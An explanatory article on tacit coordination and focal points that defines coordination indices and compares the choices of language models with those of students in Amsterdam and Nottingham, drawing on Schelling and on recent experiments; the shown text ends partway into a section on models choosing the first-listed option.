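# Do language models choose the same focal points as people? Evidence from tacit coordination and division games

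## Focal points, division games and how a match is measured

People who cannot talk to each other can often still make matching choices. Two friends who lose each other in a department store may both go to the main entrance, each expecting the other to think of it. Economists call this tacit coordination. The option people converge on, called a focal point, stands out to everyone involved but need not be any better than the alternatives. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. Recently, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models make the same choices as people.

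In Schelling's simplest puzzle, you and a partner each name "heads" or "tails" without communicating, and you both win a prize if you name the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling reports that 36 of the 42 people he asked chose heads and 6 chose tails. He called his sample unscientific, but Isoni, Sugden and Zheng note in their survey *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020) that later experimenters have widely replicated his early results on games of this kind.

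People also did well on puzzles with far more possible answers. Schelling showed 41 people a grid of sixteen squares and told them they would win if they all ticked the same one. Of the 41, 24 ticked the upper left corner. When he asked where and when they would meet somebody in New York City if they had agreed nothing beforehand, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon.

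Schelling suggested that Grand Central may have succeeded because the respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut. What stands out, he wrote, depends on "time and place and who the people are". Ordinary people lost in a circular area might all walk to its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to find each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. It also helps if the option is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. A focal point therefore depends on who is choosing and which options they see, so one has to test whether a language model would find the same option obvious.

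### Why theory cannot pick the answer

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Its standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes it as a prediction that everyone has a reason to fulfil if everyone expects it.

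Many games have several equilibria. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) gives the example of two people who lose each other in the London crowds and care only about finding each other again. Both going to the same place is an equilibrium, wherever that place is, because neither would gain by going somewhere else alone. In Schelling's puzzle, both naming heads and both naming tails are equilibria. In a third, each player in effect tosses a coin, so they match only half the time. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a theory based only on payoffs gives no reason to choose one over the other.

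Thom and colleagues also describe a game in which both players get 2 if they match on one option and 1 if they match on the other. Almost everyone chooses the better option. Yet looking for the best reply doesn't tell a player which option to choose, because the best reply is to match whatever the other player will do. People get past this somehow, perhaps by asking what "we" should do or by guessing a partner's first instinct. Schelling thought that one cannot deduce a focal point without evidence about people, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the scientific background to their Nobel prize, quotes him as saying that experimental psychology could help game theory with the choice between equilibria.

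### Four games, two of which test tacit coordination

Heads or tails is a pure coordination game. The players win only by choosing the same option, and the prize is the same whichever option they match on. The grid of squares and the meeting in New York are also pure coordination games.

In a tacit division game, the players divide something of value by making simultaneous claims without talking, and they lose if the claims conflict. Schelling's version offers two people $100, and each writes down a claim. If the claims total $100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of claims totaling exactly $100 is an equilibrium, including $99 and $1. Here the players care which equilibrium they reach, since a dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other, but both would rather have a poor share than nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

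The ultimatum game also divides a sum of money, but the players move in turn. A proposer offers a split, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer the smallest one possible. But Isoni and colleagues report that people's offers often average between 40 and 50% of the sum, that an even split is often the most common offer, and that responders often reject offers below 20%.

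In the dictator game one player decides how to divide the money and the other has no say.

Only the pure coordination game and the tacit division game test tacit coordination. In both, each player has to choose without knowing what the other has chosen, and the choices have to fit together. In an ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before deciding and has nothing to guess. The proposer has to predict what the responder will accept, but the two aren't trying to choose the same option. A dictator game requires no coordination. The ultimatum and dictator games can show whether a language model divides money as people do, but a model could do that and still be bad at finding focal points.

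Even in a tacit division game, an equal split is ambiguous evidence of a focal point. The 36 people who claimed $50 may have done so because it was the obvious amount to coordinate on, because they thought it fair, or both. Isoni and colleagues note that, in general, people may split equally because they dislike inequality or follow a social norm of equal sharing, regardless of any need to coordinate.

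Another of Schelling's puzzles removes fairness as a consideration. Two people each divide $100 into two piles, A and B, and each receives $100 if their divisions match. The piles belong to nobody, so no division is fairer than another, and any matching division would earn the money. Yet 36 out of 41 people split the money evenly. This suggests that an even split can be a focal point in its own right, though it doesn't show how much of the $50 result comes from that and how much from fairness.

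Experimenters can also keep the money the same and change a detail that standard theory ignores. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden did this in a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe. Two players received random cards that included four aces between them, worth £10 together and nothing apart. To divide the £10, both players made their demands simultaneously. The split of the aces did not change the payoffs, but it affected what players demanded. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other one, only about half of the players in each position demanded £5 (52% and 48%).

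### Measuring agreement within a group

To compare people with models we need a number for how well a group coordinates. The usual one is the coordination index, or CI: the chance that two different members of the group, drawn at random, chose the same option. Suppose that *n* people answer a question with *m* options, and that *n*ⱼ of them choose option *j*. Then

CI = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

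The formula subtracts one because the same person cannot be drawn twice. For Schelling's heads-or-tails question, it gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722, or about 0.75. Two of his respondents drawn at random would have won the prize about three times in four.

Whether 0.75 is impressive depends on how many options there were, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. The normalised coordination index, or NCI, corrects for this. It multiplies the CI by the number of options, which is the same as dividing it by the chance of a match under random choice:

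NCI = *m* × CI

An NCI of 1 means that the group did no better than random. Schelling's respondents score about 1.50 on heads or tails.

For the grid of sixteen squares, the 24 people who chose the upper left corner give a CI of about 0.34, even if we ignore every match on the other squares. That is a much lower chance of winning than 0.75, but the NCI is at least 5.4, because random choice would succeed only one time in sixteen. The highest possible NCI is the number of options, so heads or tails could never have scored above 2. We should therefore be careful when comparing NCIs from lists of different lengths.

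*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses both indices to compare people with more than 20 models. The "members" of a model group are runs. The experimenters put the same question to one model many times, or to several models, and count the answers.

### Measuring agreement between groups

The NCI measures agreement within a single group. If people and models both have a high NCI, the members of each group agree with one another, but a person and a model might still disagree.

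For that we need to draw one member from each group. Let *p*ⱼ be the share of people who choose option *j* and *q*ⱼ the share of models that do. The cross-group index is

Cross-group index = *m* × Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ

This formula has no "minus one" because the two choosers come from different groups, so the same chooser cannot be drawn twice. As before, 1 is the chance level.

The same calculation works for any two groups, including two groups of people. Schelling tried a version of heads or tails in which heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid A $2 and B $3. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's chose heads. An A and a B drawn at random would match with probability (16 × 15 + 6 × 7) / (22 × 22), about 0.58, so the cross-group index is about 1.17. That is better than chance but well below the 1.50 from the version where nobody had a reason to prefer either side.

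Two groups can also match less often than chance. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which players had to match on one of two options, X or Y. When every payoff was $5, 76% of players chose X, which gives two random players a 64% chance of matching. When one option instead paid $5.10 to one player and $5 to the other, with the amounts reversed for the other option, 52% chose X. The NCI for all players pooled together is then about 1, as expected from random choice. But the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, so the chance of a match fell to 38%, which is 0.76 on the cross-group index.

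The gap between the two measures could be much wider with language models. For example, given five options, A to E, 80% of people might choose A and 5% each of the others, while every model chooses B.

| Option | Share of people | Share of models | Chance that two people both choose it | Chance that two models both choose it | Chance that a person and a model both choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
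| A | 80% | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 100% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |
| C, D and E (each) | 5% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of any match | | | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Multiplied by five | | | **3.25** | **5** | **0.25** |

The table treats both groups as large, so the "minus one" makes no difference. People have an NCI of 3.25, which is good, and the models have an NCI of 5, which is perfect. The models therefore coordinate better with each other than people do with each other, but a person paired with a model would win only one time in twenty. This gives a cross-group index of 0.25, a quarter of what random choice would achieve.

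Random choice is the right comparison because a model that picked evenly among the five options would score exactly 1 against any group of people, whatever those people preferred. To score 0.25, the models have to agree firmly on an option that most people avoid. A group of models that reproduced the human shares exactly would score 3.25, and a model that always chose A would score 4, so a model can in principle match people more reliably than they match each other. The models' perfect NCI does not show any skill at predicting a partner's choice, because a program that always printed "B" would earn it too.

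The cross-group index is therefore the test to apply to every later result on whether models share people's focal points. Where the full shares are not available, the comparison should at least include which option each group chose most often. Two groups can have similar NCIs while favouring different options, as happened when Aharon and colleagues gave models a list of five places (Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario) and advised them to choose the one most unlike the rest. When the models had to match a partner, they scored an NCI of 2.86, almost identical to the 2.88 of people who had faced the same list. However, the models mostly chose Ontario, whereas the people had mostly chosen Florida.

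## What students in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose

Aharon and colleagues compare language models with students who made their choices in 2001. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments with these students, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, which tested two theories of how people recognise a focal point.

Each city had its own 14 lists of words, and the students worked through them under three instructions. In the pick task, they simply chose an option. In the guess task, they guessed what someone doing the pick task had chosen. In the coordinate task, they tried to choose the same option as a partner. The options moved around a computer screen on discs in Amsterdam and were printed in booklets in Nottingham.

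| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, responses | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Amsterdam, average NCI | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| Nottingham, responses | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Nottingham, average NCI | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.20 |

Pickers in both cities agreed only slightly more often than chance, and coordinators agreed much more often. In Nottingham, though, most of the improvement had already appeared in the guess task. Amsterdam's guessers agreed hardly more than its pickers did, and the large jump came only when students tried to match each other. (The averages can't tell us which city coordinated better, because the lists were different.)

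### Three kinds of salience and two theories

The three tasks build on a distinction that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden drew in a 1994 paper. An option has primary salience for you if you would pick it when you had no particular reason to choose anything. For example, you might pick Lisbon because you once had a good holiday there. An option has secondary salience if you expect it to have primary salience for other people. It has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out and both players would tend to match by following that rule. The pick task measures primary salience and the guess task measures secondary salience. The coordinate task shows what people do when they need to match, and the two theories make different predictions about that.

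According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level 0 player doesn't think about the partner and takes whatever appeals. A level 1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses the option that most people would pick. A level 2 player expects to meet players from both lower levels and tries to match them. In the version that Bardsley and colleagues tested, coordination therefore starts from people's beliefs about what others would pick by default, which the guess task measures. Coordinators might agree more than guessers do, since a player who realises that half the others will choose one option has a good reason to choose it too. But they should still choose an option that was already popular among guessers.

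In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of trying to predict what the partner will do. Each looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, and then follows it. The rule can lead them to choose an option that hardly anyone likes or expects others to like.

### The Mannheim list

One of the Amsterdam lists was Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim. Four of these are capitals, and Mannheim is a German city that few people would name as a favourite. Two players who follow the rule "choose a capital" will match only one time in four, but they will always match if both follow the rule "choose the one that isn't a capital". A team reasoner should therefore choose Mannheim, while a player who thinks about what others would pick should avoid it.

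In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that only 17% of the guessers named Mannheim, but 44% of the coordinators chose it. Random choice among the five options would give 20%, so the guessers thought Mannheim slightly less likely than average to appeal to a picker. Cognitive hierarchy theory has trouble explaining the coordinators' choices, because people who best respond to what they expect others to pick should have moved away from Mannheim.

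In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) mention two more results from the 2010 article that fit the same pattern. Given Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, coordinators most often chose Ford, the only ordinary brand. In another game the options were three 10s and one 9, and two players who picked the same option each received that number. The most common choice seems to have been 9. That makes sense if the players saw the 10s as interchangeable, because two people who each pick one of the 10s at random earn 3.33 each on average, while two who pick the 9 earn 9 each.

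Bardsley and Ule also raise an objection to reading such results as team reasoning. A player who assumes that the partner chooses at random between "a 10" and "the 9" would take the 9 as well. To separate these explanations, they had people choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If both players chose the same number, each won that amount. Otherwise, each lost the larger of the two numbers. Against a partner who chooses at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, with an expected loss of 5.2, compared with 8 for choosing 10. But the pair does best if both choose 10. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning and not a best reply to random choice, though some of the variation between people remained unexplained. This is evidence for team reasoning, but not against the version of cognitive hierarchy theory that the 2010 article tested, in which level 0 players choose what stands out to them.

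### Why Nottingham pointed the other way

One Nottingham list was much like the Mannheim list: Berlin, Calais, Paris, Prague and Rome, with Calais as the odd one out. But 51% of guessers and 61% of coordinators said Paris. Coordinators gave the guessers' most common answer somewhat more often than the guessers did, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

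The two results are not equally strong evidence, because "choose whatever most people would pick" is itself a rule that works if both players follow it. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, points out that Schelling salience and secondary salience then coincide. A team reasoner who noticed how famous Paris is might well have chosen it. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts the Nottingham choices, but they are weaker evidence against team reasoning than Mannheim is against cognitive hierarchy theory.

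Bardsley and colleagues also had questionnaire evidence on how the students had reasoned, and they concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context of the decision. Within each city, a large majority looked for a focal point in the same way. The researchers considered this agreement an achievement that neither theory describes. The students had to coordinate on how to look as well as on what to choose, because a pair will usually fail if one player looks for the odd one out and the other looks for the most famous option.

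The results can't establish a difference between the Dutch and the English, because the students, the lists and the presentation all changed at once. The lists alone might explain much of the gap. Paris arguably stands out among Berlin, Prague and Rome more than any one capital does among Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. If so, the Amsterdam students lacked the obvious favourite that the Nottingham students had, and needed another way to coordinate.

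### Would other people have chosen the same?

Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran similar tasks with business students at the University of California, San Diego. Each list had two American presidents and one Chinese city, which was always the odd one out. The presidents were either famous (Lincoln and Washington) or obscure (Buchanan and Pierce). Besides the guessers and coordinators, another group was told to look for the option that differed from the others.

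| List | Odd one out | Random choice | Guess | Coordinate | Told to find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four capitals and Mannheim (Amsterdam) | Mannheim | 20% | 17% | 44% | not tried |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin (San Diego) | Tianjin | 33% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai (San Diego) | Shanghai | 33% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin (San Diego) | Tianjin | 33% | 46% | 64% | 87% |

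Most coordinators chose the city when all three options were obscure, but they did no better than chance when the presidents were famous, with an NCI of 0.98 for the list with Shanghai and 1.03 for the list with Tianjin. The last column shows that the students could easily see which option was different, but most did not use that difference to coordinate when the names were famous.

The row with Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin is the closest to the Mannheim list, since both have an obscure odd one out among famous options. The need to match led students in Amsterdam to choose the odd one out more than twice as often as they would have at random, while students in San Diego still chose it much less often than chance. The lists differ in length and content, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two groups. Still, generalizing from the Amsterdam result would have led to the wrong prediction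 for San Diego.

*A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels* (Sontuoso and Bhatia, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of population, because it gave people in two countries identical lists. Forty residents of the United States and 40 of the United Kingdom each played ten coordination games. Each game had three words, mostly foods, whose usage differed between American and British books. Among paprika, curry and chili, for instance, chili is relatively the most American word and curry the most British. Americans chose the most American word 47% of the time and the most British one 23% of the time. The British were more evenly split, choosing the most American word 39% of the time and the most British one 35% of the time.

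Some participants also learned where their partner lived. Those who knew their partner was from their own country chose the word most typical of that country 50% of the time, compared with 42% for people who knew nothing about their partner. Those who knew their partner was from the other country chose the word most typical of their own country 31% of the time and the word most typical of their partner's country 41% of the time. This last group had only 20 people, and their choices alone did not differ significantly from random choice, but the trend across the three groups was clear. People seem to change what they treat as obvious depending on who they think their partner is.

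The position of an option also affects how often people choose it. In an earlier experiment in the same article, 91 Americans saw lists of three words in a fixed order. When a word wasn't the most common of the three in books, they still chose it 45% of the time if it was at the top, 21% if it was in the middle and 16% if it was at the bottom. People can therefore use position in a fixed list to coordinate, whatever the words are. Letting the options drift around a screen prevents this, and Gneezy and Rottenstreich had their students shuffle a set of cards for the same reason.

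An average over many problems, like the average NCIs for Amsterdam and Nottingham, can also hide large differences between groups on individual problems. In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) had 93 Israeli and 95 Chinese students assign circles on a board to squares. A pair succeeded if both players made the same assignments. Over ten boards, two random students from the same university would have succeeded 52% of the time in either country. But the Chinese did better on six of the boards and the Israelis on three, with no significant difference on the remaining one. On a board with a circle midway between two squares, the success rate was 48% for the Chinese and 34% for the Israelis, compared with 29% for British students in an older experiment. On a fully symmetrical board, the Israelis succeeded 74% of the time and the Chinese 49%. Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman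 suggest that Israelis tend to treat items on the right as focal on such boards.

Abitbol, by contrast, found little evidence that cultural groups answer differently. He put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries, recruited online from the TED Talks community. They often agreed less than Schelling's respondents had. For example, 69% chose heads, compared with 86% of Schelling's, and 18% chose the upper left square of the grid, compared with 59%. But within his sample, answers to eight of the nine questions did not differ significantly between cultural groups, and the ninth, about what time to meet, was borderline (p = 0.048). Telling people that their partner came from another culture made no significant difference either.

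This evidence is limited because the sample was small for so many countries, everyone in it spoke English and followed the same website, and nobody earned money for a match. The lower agreement on the grid may partly reflect the online format, in which people had to remember their square and mark it on the next page. Most of Schelling's questions also involve things like coins, corners and even splits, which people in many countries might see in the same way, whereas Sontuoso and Bhatia picked words for which they expected the two countries to differ. The studies are compatible if some focal points are widely shared and others are local. The lists from Amsterdam and Nottingham, which include cities and car brands, probably contain both kinds.

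The gap in time may also matter, although none of these experiments isolates its effect. The students chose in 2001, 25 years before Aharon and colleagues published their comparison with models, and the fame of a brand or city can change over that time.

If a model often fails to match the Nottingham students, people from Amsterdam, San Diego or Beijing might fail just as often, and so might Nottingham students today. The original data cannot be used to check this even for Amsterdam and Nottingham, because the two groups had different lists and so there is no cross-group index between them. Giving the same lists to models and to several present-day groups of people would show how much of any gap is specific to models and how much also separates other people from the Nottingham students of 2001.

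## How closely language models match those students overall

Aharon and colleagues gave the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham lists to more than 20 language models, with the same three tasks: pick, guess and coordinate. The models agreed with one another about as well as the students had, and often better. But another result, from mixing the students' answers with one model's, implies that a Nottingham student and that model would match about as often as if the model chose at random, or less often.

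All the results in this section come from the plain prompt, which lists the options, the points each is worth and the rules, but gives no advice on how to choose. The questions are much like the students', except that in the guess and coordinate tasks the prompt describes the partner as "another LLM". This difference is important for interpreting the results.

The researchers gave each model each list in three random orders, 30 times per order, for a total of 90 runs per list. They kept the models' default settings, which leave some randomness in the output, so a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs.

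The main analysis uses seven models from 2024 or 2025: three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-oss, one with 20 billion and one with 120 billion. Aharon and colleagues focused on these models because anyone can download them and read the full reasoning they write before answering.

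The table shows the average NCIs for two of the families. For each list, the researchers merged the answers of all the models in a family and calculated the NCI.

| | Students | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
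| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

(The students' averages differ by up to 0.03 from those in the original article.)

Llama scored higher than the students in every row, and Qwen did in every row but the last. Their lead is largest in the pick task, where nobody was trying to match anyone. When the students went from picking to coordinating, their NCI rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cases, so most of the models' agreement was already present in the pick task.

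Llama's high score is less surprising than it looks, because its pick index compares repeated answers from three closely related models, while the students' index compares about 50 people, each with their own tastes. If you could ask one student the same question 90 times and she forgot each answer before the next, she would probably name the same favourite most of the time and score far above 1.12. A high NCI for a family of models shows that they are consistent, which is useful if copies of one model have to work together, but that is different from 50 strangers converging on one answer.

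An NCI of about 2 is also not especially high for models this similar. With five options the maximum is 5, and a pair could reach it by both following the same rule that ignores the order of the list, such as picking the first option alphabetically. The models evidently didn't share such a rule.

The models may have relied on a worse strategy, choosing by the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues report that this order had a particularly large influence on the models, which often explained that they took the first option because another language model would probably do the same. This strategy works poorly when a partner may see a differently ordered list, but it can still produce a respectable NCI in this experiment because there were only three orders. Suppose every run takes the first of five options. Two runs drawn at random saw the same order about a third of the time, and those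 runs always match. Otherwise, they match only if the two orders begin with the same option, which has a one in five chance if the orders are random. The chance of a match is then about 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20, or 0.46, which gives an expected NCI of 2.3. Even if all three orders began with different options, the NCI would be about 1.6.

Llama and Qwen scored between 1.77 and 2.50. Scores in this range can arise without any shared sense of which option stands out. This doesn't mean that the models always took the first option, and the figure of 2.3 would be lower for a merged family whose members had seen different orders. Counting only matches between runs that saw different orders would be a better test.

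### Why the students lead in one comparison and trail in another

In their main text, Aharon and colleagues say that humans clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham. That comparison pools the answers of all seven models, from three companies. The table above pools answers only within a model family, and it shows Llama ahead of the students on the Nottingham coordinate task, by 2.50 to 2.18, and Qwen nearly level with them.

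To see why this matters, imagine mixing two groups, A and B, in equal numbers and drawing two members at random. A quarter of the time both come from A, a quarter of the time both come from B, and half of the time there is one from each. So

Pooled index = ¼ × NCI of A + ¼ × NCI of B + ½ × cross-group index

If A is Llama and B is Qwen, the first two terms add up to 1.16 on the Nottingham coordinate task. The mixture would beat the students' 2.18 only if the cross-group index were above 2.04, so Llama's and Qwen's answers would have to match each other almost as well as Qwen's match among themselves. If the two families' most common answers differ, the mixture falls behind the students even though neither family is far behind on its own. The real pool also includes GPT-oss, which adds more chances for a mismatch.

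According to an appendix to the same article, the students stayed ahead on the guess and coordinate tasks in Nottingham even when the models came from one family. The table supports this only for Qwen on the coordinate task. The claim is wrong for Llama and may be true for GPT-oss, which has no column in the table.

The more useful comparison depends on who the partner will be. A company running many copies of one model would care about the figures within a model family. If the partner could be any company's model, the pooled result is more relevant, and in that comparison the Nottingham students did better than the models.

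### Model size and the closed models

Aharon and colleagues also ran the plain prompt on smaller models, down to 1 billion parameters for Llama and 0.5 billion for Qwen, and on GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are available only through their makers' services. They chart these results without giving averages, so they give no figure for how much size matters on the word lists or how far the newer models differ from the seven in the main analysis. They print figures on size only for a board game in which players' interests partly conflict.

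Even a clear trend in these charts would leave the main question open, because they plot NCIs and not cross-group indices.

### Mixing the students' answers with a model's

The relevant evidence is a small table in the appendix. For each task, Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from the students, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined, and reported how much higher or lower the combined sample's NCI was than the students'.

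| | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | +0.09 | −0.19 |
| Guess | −0.17 | −0.68 |
| Coordinate | −0.54 | −0.87 |

The index fell most in the coordinate task. In Nottingham, the students' NCI was 2.18, so the pooled index was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. If half of the answers had come from people choosing at random, who score 1 on both indices, the pooled index would have been ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1, or about 1.30. GPT-oss-120B therefore reduced the students' agreement almost exactly as much as random choice would have. In Amsterdam, random choice would have lowered the index by 0.64, slightly more than the model did.

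The same formula puts a limit on the cross-group index between the students and the model. Write *M* for the model's own NCI and *X* for the cross-group index. For the Nottingham coordinate task,

1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × *M* + ½ × *X*

which gives *X* = 1.53 − ½*M*. The article doesn't print *M* for GPT-oss-120B, but no group can have an NCI much below 1, because 1 is what a completely even spread of choices would produce. Setting *M* to 1 gives the highest possible value of *X*, about 1.03. If the model agreed with itself more than that, its match with the students must have been worse.

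| If the model's own NCI was | Cross-group index, Amsterdam | Cross-group index, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| *Two students, for comparison* | *1.85* | *2.18* |

On a list of five options, two Nottingham students would match 44% of the time. A student and GPT-oss-120B would match at most 21% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. If the model was about as consistent as Llama and Qwen, with an NCI of 2 or more, they would match at most 11% of the time. The model would then be settling on options that most of the students avoided, much like the imaginary models that always chose B in the earlier example.

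The Amsterdam limit is looser. An index of 1.20 would be a little better than chance but far below the students' 1.85. If the model's NCI was around 2, the match was worse than chance here too.

In the guess task, the highest possible cross-group index is about 1.1 in both cities. The one gain in the table, +0.09 for picking in Amsterdam, does not necessarily mean that the students and the model agreed. The students hardly agreed with each other when they picked, so adding a more consistent chooser can raise the pooled index even if it chooses different things. If the model's NCI were 2, for example, the cross-group index for that picking task would be 0.86.

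This calculation is valid only if the combined sample contains students and model answers in equal proportions, which is the natural reading of the article's description but isn't stated there. The published changes must also be simple averages over the 14 lists in each city, measured from the same student averages as in the first table. If so, the calculation can use averages instead of single lists, because the formula only adds up the indices in fixed proportions.

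The Nottingham limit is also subject to sampling error because each sample had only 50 answers, and the article gives no margin of error for the changes. An error of 0.05 in the pooled index would shift the cross-group index by 0.10. The limit could therefore be somewhat above or below 1.03, but only a large error would bring it near 2.18.

Even with an average near chance, the model may have matched the students well on some lists and almost never on others. The calculation also covers only GPT-oss-120B. Llama and Qwen might match the students better or worse, but we can't tell which from their NCIs.

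### The models were told to match another model

The students had to match other students, whereas the models had to match "another LLM", so GPT-oss-120B's different choices may not be a failure. If it expected other language models to choose an option that few people would choose, then it was right to choose that option too, and a student's answer would have been a mistake.

People make this kind of adjustment too. Some of Sontuoso and Bhatia's participants did so when they knew their partner lived in the other country, but that doesn't suggest they had lost their sense of what stood out at home.

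There is some evidence that the label affected the models, since they often justified taking the first option by saying that another language model would do so. A model's stated reasons aren't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer, but these at least refer to the partner described in the prompt. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post, describes a simpler test of focal points in which several models were also told that their partners were AI models.

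The pick task avoids this problem because it involves no partner. The cross-group index for this task in Nottingham is 0.92 or less, so the model's choices didn't resemble the students' even when it had nobody to match. But this is weak evidence about focal points. The students' own NCI for picking was only 1.20, so even a second group of identical students would have matched them hardly more often than chance.

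The experiment measures whether a student trying to match another student makes the same choice as a model trying to match another model. GPT-oss-120B and the Nottingham students mostly chose differently. This supports the warning by Aharon and colleagues against assuming that the same things are salient to language models and people. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could match a person if it were told that it was playing with one.

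The obvious test would be to rerun the coordinate task, changing only "another LLM" to "a person". The culture prompt mentions a human partner, but it also tells the model which city it comes from and asks it to consider what people there would like, so any improvement could come from those additions rather than from the human partner.

### The lists were already public

The students' choices were published years before these models were trained. *The Nature of Salience Revisited*, a 2006 discussion paper by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, described the research, and the journal article followed in 2010. Either may have been in the models' training data, along with later articles that discuss the same lists.

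A model that had memorized the results could have used them to give the students' most common answers. This would have raised the cross-group index, so memorization can't explain why the index was so low. Perhaps the results were not in the models' training data, or the models did not connect them with the question, or did not use them because the partner was another model.

Memorization is a bigger concern where a model and the students agree than where they differ. If a model chooses Paris from the Nottingham list of cities, it may be picking the obvious city, as the students did, or repeating their answer from its training data. Testing people and models on new lists before anyone publishes the answers would distinguish these explanations.

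## Where the choices differ, list by list, and what prompts change

Aharon and colleagues examine four Nottingham lists on which people and models chose differently. Three of them (times of the week, places and prizes) had the largest gaps between the students' NCI and the models', so the four are not a fair sample of the 14 lists.

| Options | Students' usual answer | Models' usual answer, plain prompt |
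|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979 |
| Win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | Win money | Win chocolate |

The middle column shows students' answers when they guessed or tried to match, except for the years, where it shows only their guesses. Their answers varied much more when they simply picked.

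Saturday night is a time for rest and seeing friends in most cultures, as Aharon and colleagues point out, so a student trying to match another student would hardly need to think further. The models mostly gave one of two answers, which was enough for fairly good agreement, but the article doesn't name those answers.

The students agreed even more strongly about the prizes. Their NCI in the coordinate task was 4.33 out of 5, which is what 44 people would score if 41 of them chose money. The models scored 2.71, mostly by choosing chocolate. A matching pair earns points rather than the prize it names, so chocolate would have worked as well as money if everyone had chosen it. Thinking about a partner raised the students' score from 1.46 when picking to 3.58 when guessing and 4.33 when coordinating. It did not raise the models' score, which was 2.80 when picking and 1.89 when guessing.

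Aharon and colleagues attribute the students' choice to some distinctive feature of money rather than to culture, but they don't say what that feature is. A simpler explanation may be that nearly everyone wants money and knows that others do too. The paper doesn't explain the choice of chocolate.

On the list of years, 2000 is a round number, the only year that doesn't start with 19, and 19 years from its nearest neighbour. Many models chose 1979 instead because it is the only prime number on the list. This rule works if both players follow it, just as Schelling's mathematicians could have met at the centre of gravity. It fails with students because few of them would know that 1981 is not prime (it is 7 × 283).

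Students who just picked a year favoured 1981 and, less strongly, 1980. Aharon and colleagues suggest that the students associated these years with events in Nottingham, perhaps involving its sports teams. But the students answered in 2001, and many were probably born around 1980 or 1981, which seems a simpler explanation.

### Choosing whatever comes first

On the list of places, the models chose the first option almost every time, whichever place it was.

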